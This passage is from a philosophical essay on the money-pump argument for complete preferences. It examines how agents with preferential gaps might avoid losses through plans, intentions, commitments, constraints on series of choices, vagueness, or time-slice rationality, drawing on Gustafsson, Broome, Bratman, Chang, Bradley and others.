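Suppose that rationality allows an agent with gaps to stick to its plan but does not require it to. An agent that sticks to its plan then avoids every loss in these trees, and none of its choices is irrational. (Gustafsson avoids the word "permitted" here. In his view, when an agent has a gap between two options, neither is rationally permitted, but neither is irrational. He adds that this makes no difference to his argument.)

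The money-pump argument for completeness still works despite this concession, because it depends on what the agent could do without being irrational, not on what it will do. At the last point of the Precaution pump, the agent could still take B− without being irrational, so the precautionary rule still leads it to take A− at the start. An agent that accepts the rule therefore can't avoid the pump by having a plan that it may rationally abandon.

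An agent that rejects the rule can rely on a prediction about itself. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally *expect* to keep to its plan, but doesn't make clear whether deviating would be irrational. If the agent knows that it usually keeps to its plans, it can refuse A− and continue towards A. The expected scores calculated earlier show that this doesn't go against its preferences. In practice, a reliable habit then protects the agent just as well as an obligation would. An agent without the habit may end up with A− or B−, and this account doesn't imply that its last choice is irrational.

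### Does separability beg the question?

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* expresses a common suspicion in its title and asks why an agent couldn't look at the whole tree and plan accordingly. This is a fair complaint about the simplest money pump, which works only if the agent treats each choice as its last. Gustafsson doesn't find that pump convincing either, and the agents in his own pumps know the whole tree. Under separability, they can remember everything they have refused, but those memories can't affect which of the remaining options it is rational to choose.

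Resolute agents reject this restriction, so Gustafsson has to defend it. Against agents with cyclic preferences, he can argue that it is irrational to choose what one disprefers, all things considered, which people can accept whatever they think of separability. He can't use this argument against agents with gaps, because they never choose what they disprefer in these trees. He can only claim that neither a lost option nor an earlier plan is a reason to avoid A−, and someone who doubts separability is likely to doubt that too. His defence is therefore weakest for agents with gaps, although the argument for completeness is aimed at them.

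But the other side has a similar problem. Someone who thinks that taking A− is *irrational* needs to explain why. Pointing out that the agent could have had A is not enough, because the two sides disagree about whether that matters. Someone who only thinks that taking B is *reasonable* has less to prove, since the agent doesn't prefer A− to B.

### Losses without an irrational choice

An agent that gives up A and then takes A− may never have chosen irrationally, but Gustafsson would still find fault with its preferences. If having a gap in its preferences is irrational, the agent is irrational at every moment it has the gap, and the loss only reveals this. He allows that there may be requirements on how an agent acts over time, but he thinks an agent can't violate one without also violating some requirement at a particular moment.

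Brian Hedden compares losses of this kind to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, although neither is irrational. Similarly, the successive stages of one person's life might each choose rationally but together produce a loss. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. The stages of an agent in a money pump have the same preferences and know what earlier stages chose, so they should be able to coordinate.

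This reply is less convincing for an agent with gaps in its preferences. Shared preferences don't settle whether the stages should aim for A or for B. If the first stage gives up A in order to get B, the second can cooperate by taking B, and Jaffray interprets resolute choice as this kind of cooperation. But under separability, nothing the second stage knows about the first can make taking A− irrational. The first stage could play safe by keeping A, but in the Precaution pump this kind of caution leads to the loss.

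Rabinowicz doubts more generally that exploitability proves irrationality. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works against agents with foresight because the exploiter is persistent. In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter repeats offers that the agent has refused, making at most three offers in total. To support his doubt, Rabinowicz compares his pump to a series of bets against someone who violates Reflection, roughly the principle that one's present probabilities should match the ones one expects to have later. Those bets guarantee a loss only if the bookmaker is persistent too.

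Gustafsson himself does not think it is always irrational to end up with less than one could have had. In his Infinite Money Pump, a trader makes an agent an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's money. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay a little extra. The agent has complete preferences and always prefers more money, so there is no best point at which to stop. It could plan to stop after some huge number of offers, but Gustafsson objects that the number would be arbitrary and that the agent would prefer to go on once it got there. He tentatively suggests walking away at the start, even though this means passing up a certain gain. In his view, an agent shows irrationality when it pays for something it could have kept for free. If passing up a certain gain also showed irrationality, money-pump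 arguments would imply that clearly rational preferences are irrational.

This distinction makes his argument for completeness easier to resist. Suppose the agent in the Precaution pump starts with A, refuses B and ends up with B−. It could have had B, but it has not paid for something it could have kept, because it started with A and does not prefer A to B−. To count this sequence as irrational, Gustafsson needs the principle that single sourings are irrational, which he acknowledges is broader than the principle against exploitation. The broader principle covers only a pair of choices, so it doesn't make the agent who walks away from the infinite series irrational, but it needs support beyond the wrongness of being exploited. Someone who rejects both this principle and the general precautionary rule can allow the agent to refuse B at the third point, and the pump then forces no loss.

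## Can a plan give a reason to choose between options that cannot be ranked?

The agent has no preference between B and A−, so if it should take B, something else must explain why. An obvious candidate is the agent's intention, since it may have given up A to get B and still intend to get B at the second choice. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that such an intention is not a reason, although he thinks it still affects what is rational.

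### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Broome's example has the same structure as the Single-Souring pump. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Staying at home is A, turning back at the foot of the mountain is A−, and the sacrifice is B. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving one's son are such different values that neither option is better, and that they aren't equally good. So it seems permissible for Abraham to set out, and also to turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that Abraham can easily end up with something worse than he could have had, even if each choice makes sense.

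Broome denies that intending to sacrifice Isaac would give Abraham a reason to go on. Suppose you have no reason for or against an act, and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention were a reason, you would now have a reason to do it and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect. He calls this the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Michael Bratman, who raised it earlier.

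Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, strengthens the objection with the example of a patient who wrongly believes that he has decisive reason to take a harmful drug. Suppose that deciding to take the drug would give him a reason to take it. If the harm is slight enough, that reason outweighs it, and the decision makes his false belief true.

Preferential gaps add another difficulty, because a small extra reason doesn't close them. With the scores used so far, B = (3, 8) and A− = (7, 3), so an intention to get B would have to add four points to B's score on the first standard to make B better than A−. An intention that counted as only a minor reason would leave the two options unranked.

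Broome still holds that intentions have normative force if the agent does not repudiate them, according to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*. Cullity reports Broome's original formula for the link between ends and means: you ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe that some act is a necessary means to it, you intend that act. The "ought" governs the whole conditional, so you can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end. An agent that still intends to get B can't rationally take A−, but it can drop the intention.

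In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome revisits this answer using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France. The student can stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, he turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. In 2001, Broome held that the student does nothing wrong. Intentions tend to persist, and this may keep him at home, but only as a matter of cause and effect. By 2013, Broome thought that rationality also forbids abandoning an intention without thinking about it, though a student who does think about it may still leave.

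This gives the agent in the tree little protection. Broome's requirement to take B applies only if the agent intends to get B and hasn't reconsidered, so it doesn't apply to an agent that reaches the second choice without a plan.

Cullity suggests that a decision can matter by removing a reason. Suppose Melbourne and Tasmania are equally good or incommensurate as holiday destinations, and you have a decisive reason not to visit both. You decide on Tasmania, and will go unless you change your mind. You then no longer have a sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, or to accept a map of it. This avoids bootstrapping, because the decision adds no reason to go to Tasmania. In the tree, a decision to get B would likewise remove the sufficient reason to take A−. But the argument assumes that the agent keeps the decision, so it doesn't explain why the agent shouldn't change it.

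### How well resolute agents fare

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen start from how the agent deliberates rather than from the merits of a single act. Their best-known case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you always choose the act that serves you best at the time, you can foresee that you won't drink, so you can't form the intention.

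Gauthier and McClennen conclude that rationality means following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, even when that procedure prescribes an act that does not best serve them. Gauthier writes that "sometimes my life will go better if I am able to commit myself" (quoted in Mintoff (2022), *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*). Mintoff classes this as a view on which intentions are reasons by themselves, without desires or preferences. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, states the general test behind the view, which is that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance rationality's aim if we obeyed it. On this view, someone who did well to adopt the plan to drink is therefore rationally *required* to drink. Many philosophers regard this result as a reason to reject the theory.

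Taking B requires much less of the agent than drinking the toxin, because the agent has no preference against it. But the argument for taking B is also weaker. The plan to drink earns a million dollars, whereas the plan to give up A for B leads to something the agent doesn't prefer to A. The agent also doesn't prefer B to A−, so it can't claim to have done better than someone who abandoned the plan.

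The advantage of resoluteness appears only when we compare whole procedures. The naive agent that tosses coins gets A− a quarter of the time and has an expected score of (6.5, 4.25). A resolute agent that plans for A three times in four and for B otherwise does better, with (6.75, 4.25). But a resolute agent that gives the two plans equal chances scores (5.5, 5.5), which the agent cannot rank against the naive result. Resoluteness therefore ensures that no other procedure is better, but it doesn't ensure that the resolute procedure is better than every irresolute one. Thornley's and Petersen's rules achieve the same in this tree, so the argument supports avoiding A−, but not specifically by sticking to a plan.

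As Gauthier and McClennen present it, the requirement applies to a plan that the agent did well to adopt, so it does not cover an agent that never adopted one. The test of procedures seems to apply more widely. In the surprise version of the counterfactual mugging, the procedure with the best prospects is to follow the policy one *would* have adopted. Someone who judges procedures by their prospects before the coin lands therefore has a reason to be updateless.

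Gauthier compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. That comparison doesn't support taking B, because B is not better than A. He could require the agent to take B only if he asked that carrying out the plan be no worse than never having adopted it, instead of better.

### The stability of plans

Bratman starts from the idea that people are planning creatures, whose plans let them pursue complex personal and social goals only if they take those plans seriously. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, taking a plan seriously involves a general rational pressure to stick to it as long as there is no problem with it. It also involves considering how one will see matters when the plan ends, which normally rules out changes one will regret.

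The ban on regret works well against temptation. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting, which adds an electric current too small to notice and earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet prefers 0 to the agony of 1,000. If he revises his plan whenever he prefers to move up, he will end in agony and regret it. On Bratman's view, he should therefore pick a stopping point and keep to it.

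Regret is less useful in the choice between A− and B because, as Gustafsson points out, an agent that takes A− has no reason to regret passing up B. Abraham might wish he had never set out, but not wish that he had killed Isaac. Bratman's view therefore has to rely on the general pressure to stick to plans. On this view, Abraham should go through with whichever plan he adopted, even though his preferences also allow the alternative.

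That pressure needs a justification, since someone like Gustafsson will ask what is wrong with abandoning a plan that one doesn't prefer to carry out. Bratman's later work connects it with self-governance over time. On his view, a person who settles on one of two unranked projects and then drifts to the other is not directing their own life. But incomplete preferences also allow self-defeat in the strict sense examined in *Self-Defeating Self-Governance* (Andreou, 2023), where people can defeat values they identify with although nothing "alien" is guiding them. Abraham may act on his own values at both choices. The problem is how the choices fit together, and someone who does not already care about that may not see it as a loss of control.

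Bratman's account requires an agent to stick to its plan unless the plan turns out to have a problem. The appeal of A− would not normally count as a problem, since the agent knew of it when it made the plan. In 2014 and 2018 Bratman suggested that the pressure may be to change one's preferences rather than to act against them. This would mean ranking A− and B, which the agent doesn't need to do. On either version, an agent that never made a plan is under no such pressure.

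### Commitments

Ruth Chang holds that people can create reasons by an act of will. She distinguishes these willed reasons from given reasons, which don't depend on the will, and allows the will to create a reason only when given reasons "run out", as they do when the options cannot be ranked. On this view, no one could will a reason to drink Kavka's toxin, because the given reasons against drinking it are decisive.

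Broome applies this idea to Sartre's student. If the student commits himself to his mother on the first day, staying becomes more valuable to him, and he goes wrong if he leaves by the dangerous route on the second. Broome finds this only a partial solution, because the new value may still leave staying and going unranked, just as a mild sweetening does. Chang might answer that a willed reason applies only after the given reasons have failed to settle the matter, so it doesn't have to outweigh them. Broome's other objection is harder to answer. Chang accepts that people can drift into a choice without committing themselves, and a student who drifts on the first day does nothing wrong by leaving on the second.

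On this account, an agent that commits to B is required to take B, but nothing requires it to commit. The account does not cover plans the agent never adopted. Plausibly, if willing creates the reason, the agent can also remove the reason by ceasing to will. A commitment would then protect the agent no more firmly than Broome's intentions do.

Chang also wrote in 2005 that the permissibility of choosing either of two such items "must be constrained by one's other choices". Seamus Bradley builds a theory on this remark, using a puzzle by Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 into one of two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba-diving trip. On Tuesday you take one box. You can't rank the holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't change that. If you put the money with the safari and then take the scuba trip, you give up $50 for nothing. This is the Dual-Souring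 pump with holidays in place of A and B.

Bradley denies that every maximal option is permissible. He argues that when an agent can't rank the maximal options, its preferences don't determine which ones it may choose, so it needs a procedure for picking. He thinks some of these procedures are more rational than others, although people usually regard picking as arbitrary, as when someone takes one of two identical soup cans. On his view, a rational procedure favours the option that fits the agent's earlier choices.

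Bradley holds that a choice commits an agent to later choices, much as asserting a claim commits someone to its logical consequences, even those they have not thought of. On this view, an agent that gives up A is committed to choosing B over A−, even without a conscious plan or a separate act of will. He adds that the commitment need not be strong, because the agent has no preference against it. There may be no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday, but a policy of exercising regularly has benefits.

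Bradley leaves open whether the favoured option is obligatory or only recommended, and suggests that a commitment may weaken over time or be overridden by a change of heart. His theory requires less of the agent than Bratman's or Chang's, but it still requires an earlier choice. In the tree where a coin decides whether the agent chooses between a and b or between c and d, the agent makes only one choice, so it has no earlier commitment that could rule out the policy bc, whereas an updateless agent can compare the policies without one.

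### Judging the series

One can also apply the standard of rationality to the whole series of choices. Andreou does this in *Choosing Well*, which includes her chapter on self-governance. She argues that incomplete and cyclic preferences can be rational, but that some of the patterns of choice they encourage are irrational. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) quotes one of her principles, that it is irrational to make a choice or series of choices that leads to Y if Y is worse than an alternative X in one dimension of concern and identical to it in all others.

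This principle directly forbids giving up A and then taking A−. Unlike Gustafsson's argument, it doesn't address which of the two choices was irrational. But once the agent has given up A, taking B is the only way to avoid completing the forbidden series.

Andreou also thinks that people judge options as "poor", "good" or "great" as well as comparing them, and that a series of choices should not lead to a lower category than necessary. This helps the man with the electrical device, for whom some settings are clearly terrible. It doesn't help with a single souring, since A and A− may both be great. But if someone repeats the offer until the first score has fallen from 8 to 4, the agent may well end up in a lower category.

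Thoma replies that these categories are unnecessary once we evaluate a series of choices as a whole, because a suitable rule based on preferences already excludes the bad outcomes. When preferences are transitive, ordinary maximality is enough if it is applied to everything the agent could have reached. But Thoma doubts that preferences are the final standard, because people usually form them after considering the reasons for and against each option, and can get them wrong. On her view, the final standard is the underlying attitudes, such as caring about pay or artistic satisfaction, so the standards in the example are more basic than the preferences derived from them.

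An agent can satisfy a constraint on the series without having a plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman make a similar point about someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo. One more second never matters, but the person must stop in time to finish. They don't need to stop when they had planned to, or to have a plan at all. The agent in the tree likewise only has to end with A or B, and may change its mind about which while both are available.

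Andreou's constraint is a requirement, and it applies even to agents that have adopted no plan. However, she exempts unexpected developments, at least with respect to the categories, and constrains only choices that the agent makes. In the coin tree, an agent that takes b on heads has made only one choice, which is acceptable, so there is no series of choices for the constraint to rule out.

### A wrong choice that no one can locate

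Broome now thinks the student does go wrong, but not because of any intention. He argues that "better than" is vague when options are incommensurate. A vague comparison has several admissible *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise, and is definitely true if it holds on all of them. In the running example, each sharpening can be a weight w on the first standard. A is then worth 3 + 5w, A− is worth 3 + 4w, and B is worth 8 − 5w.

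| Weight on the first standard | Better of A and B | Better of A− and B | Mistaken step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | B | B | Taking A− |
| Between 1/2 and 5/9 | A | B | Both |
| Above 5/9 | A | A− | Giving up A |

Whatever the weight, at least one step is a mistake, so an agent that takes both has definitely done something it shouldn't. But neither step is a mistake at every weight, so it may be impossible to say which one was wrong.

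It may seem to follow that an agent that has given up A ought to take B. The philosopher Luke Elson argues for this from the premise that the agent ought not both to give up A and to take A−. He concludes that once the agent has irrevocably given up A, it ought not to take A−.

Broome replies that the premise may no longer hold after the first choice. Suppose both routes to Britain are definitely better than staying, and the safe route is the best option. The student ought not to turn down the safe route and then take the dangerous one. But if he has turned down the safe route, he ought to take the dangerous one, since it is still better than staying. Broome therefore allows the student in the original case to regret his first choice and partly undo it.

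This account explains why the sequence looks wrong and still leaves the agent free at the second choice, whatever it planned. But it depends on treating the gap as vagueness. If neither option is better and nothing about the comparison is vague, as Sen's example of completed reasoning suggests, Broome finds no way to show that the student must have gone wrong.

### Only the present

Hedden denies that rationality requires choices to fit together over time. On his view, *time-slice rationality*, every principle of rationality concerns a single moment, and what is rational for an agent depends only on its present mental state. An intention the agent still has is part of that state, so Hedden could accept that it is incoherent to intend to get B while choosing A−. But once the agent has dropped an intention, it no longer affects what is rational. Seamus Bradley reads Hedden as accepting that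 someone may put $50 in one box on Monday and take the other box on Tuesday.

A defender of this view has to explain why leaving the $50 behind seems irrational. One explanation is that it would be irrational to *choose that plan* on Monday, when a better one is available, and people may judge the finished sequence as if a single decision had produced it. Ryan Doody suggests instead that we want to tell flattering stories about ourselves, and such sequences make this difficult. Both explain the intuition without assuming a rational requirement on choices over time. Neither refutes someone who has the intuition and trusts it, and the disagreement over whether there is such a requirement largely repeats the dispute over separability.

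Sarah Moss proposes a way to choose under indeterminate preferences that also relies only on the agent's present state. As Bradley describes it, the agent identifies with one admissible completion of its preferences and does what that completion ranks highest. An agent that gives up A this way must have identified with a completion that gives the first standard a weight of at most 1/2. With any such weight, B is worth at least 5.5 and A− at most 5, so an agent that keeps the same weight takes B because of how it now ranks the options rather than because of its past. J. R. G. Williams considers the related idea that the choice itself changes the agent's mind, so that giving up A eliminates every weight above 1/2.

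Identification also works for plans that the agent never adopted. An agent that always uses the same weight avoids bc in the coin tree, even if the problem comes as a surprise, because no weight supports both b and c. But its preferences are in effect complete for as long as it identifies with that weight. Bradley objects that such an agent can never choose a compromise that is second best on every completion. For example, a third career with a score of (5, 5) is not worse than A or B, but no weight makes it best. This objection again matters less if the agent can randomize, since a fair coin toss between A and B scores (5.5, 5.5).

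Identification can also change over time. Moss discusses a change of heart in someone like Sartre's student, who may reassess a serious conflict of values. If the agent gives up A while identifying with a weight of 0.4 and later identifies with 0.6, it will take A−, and its ranking at that point will support the choice.
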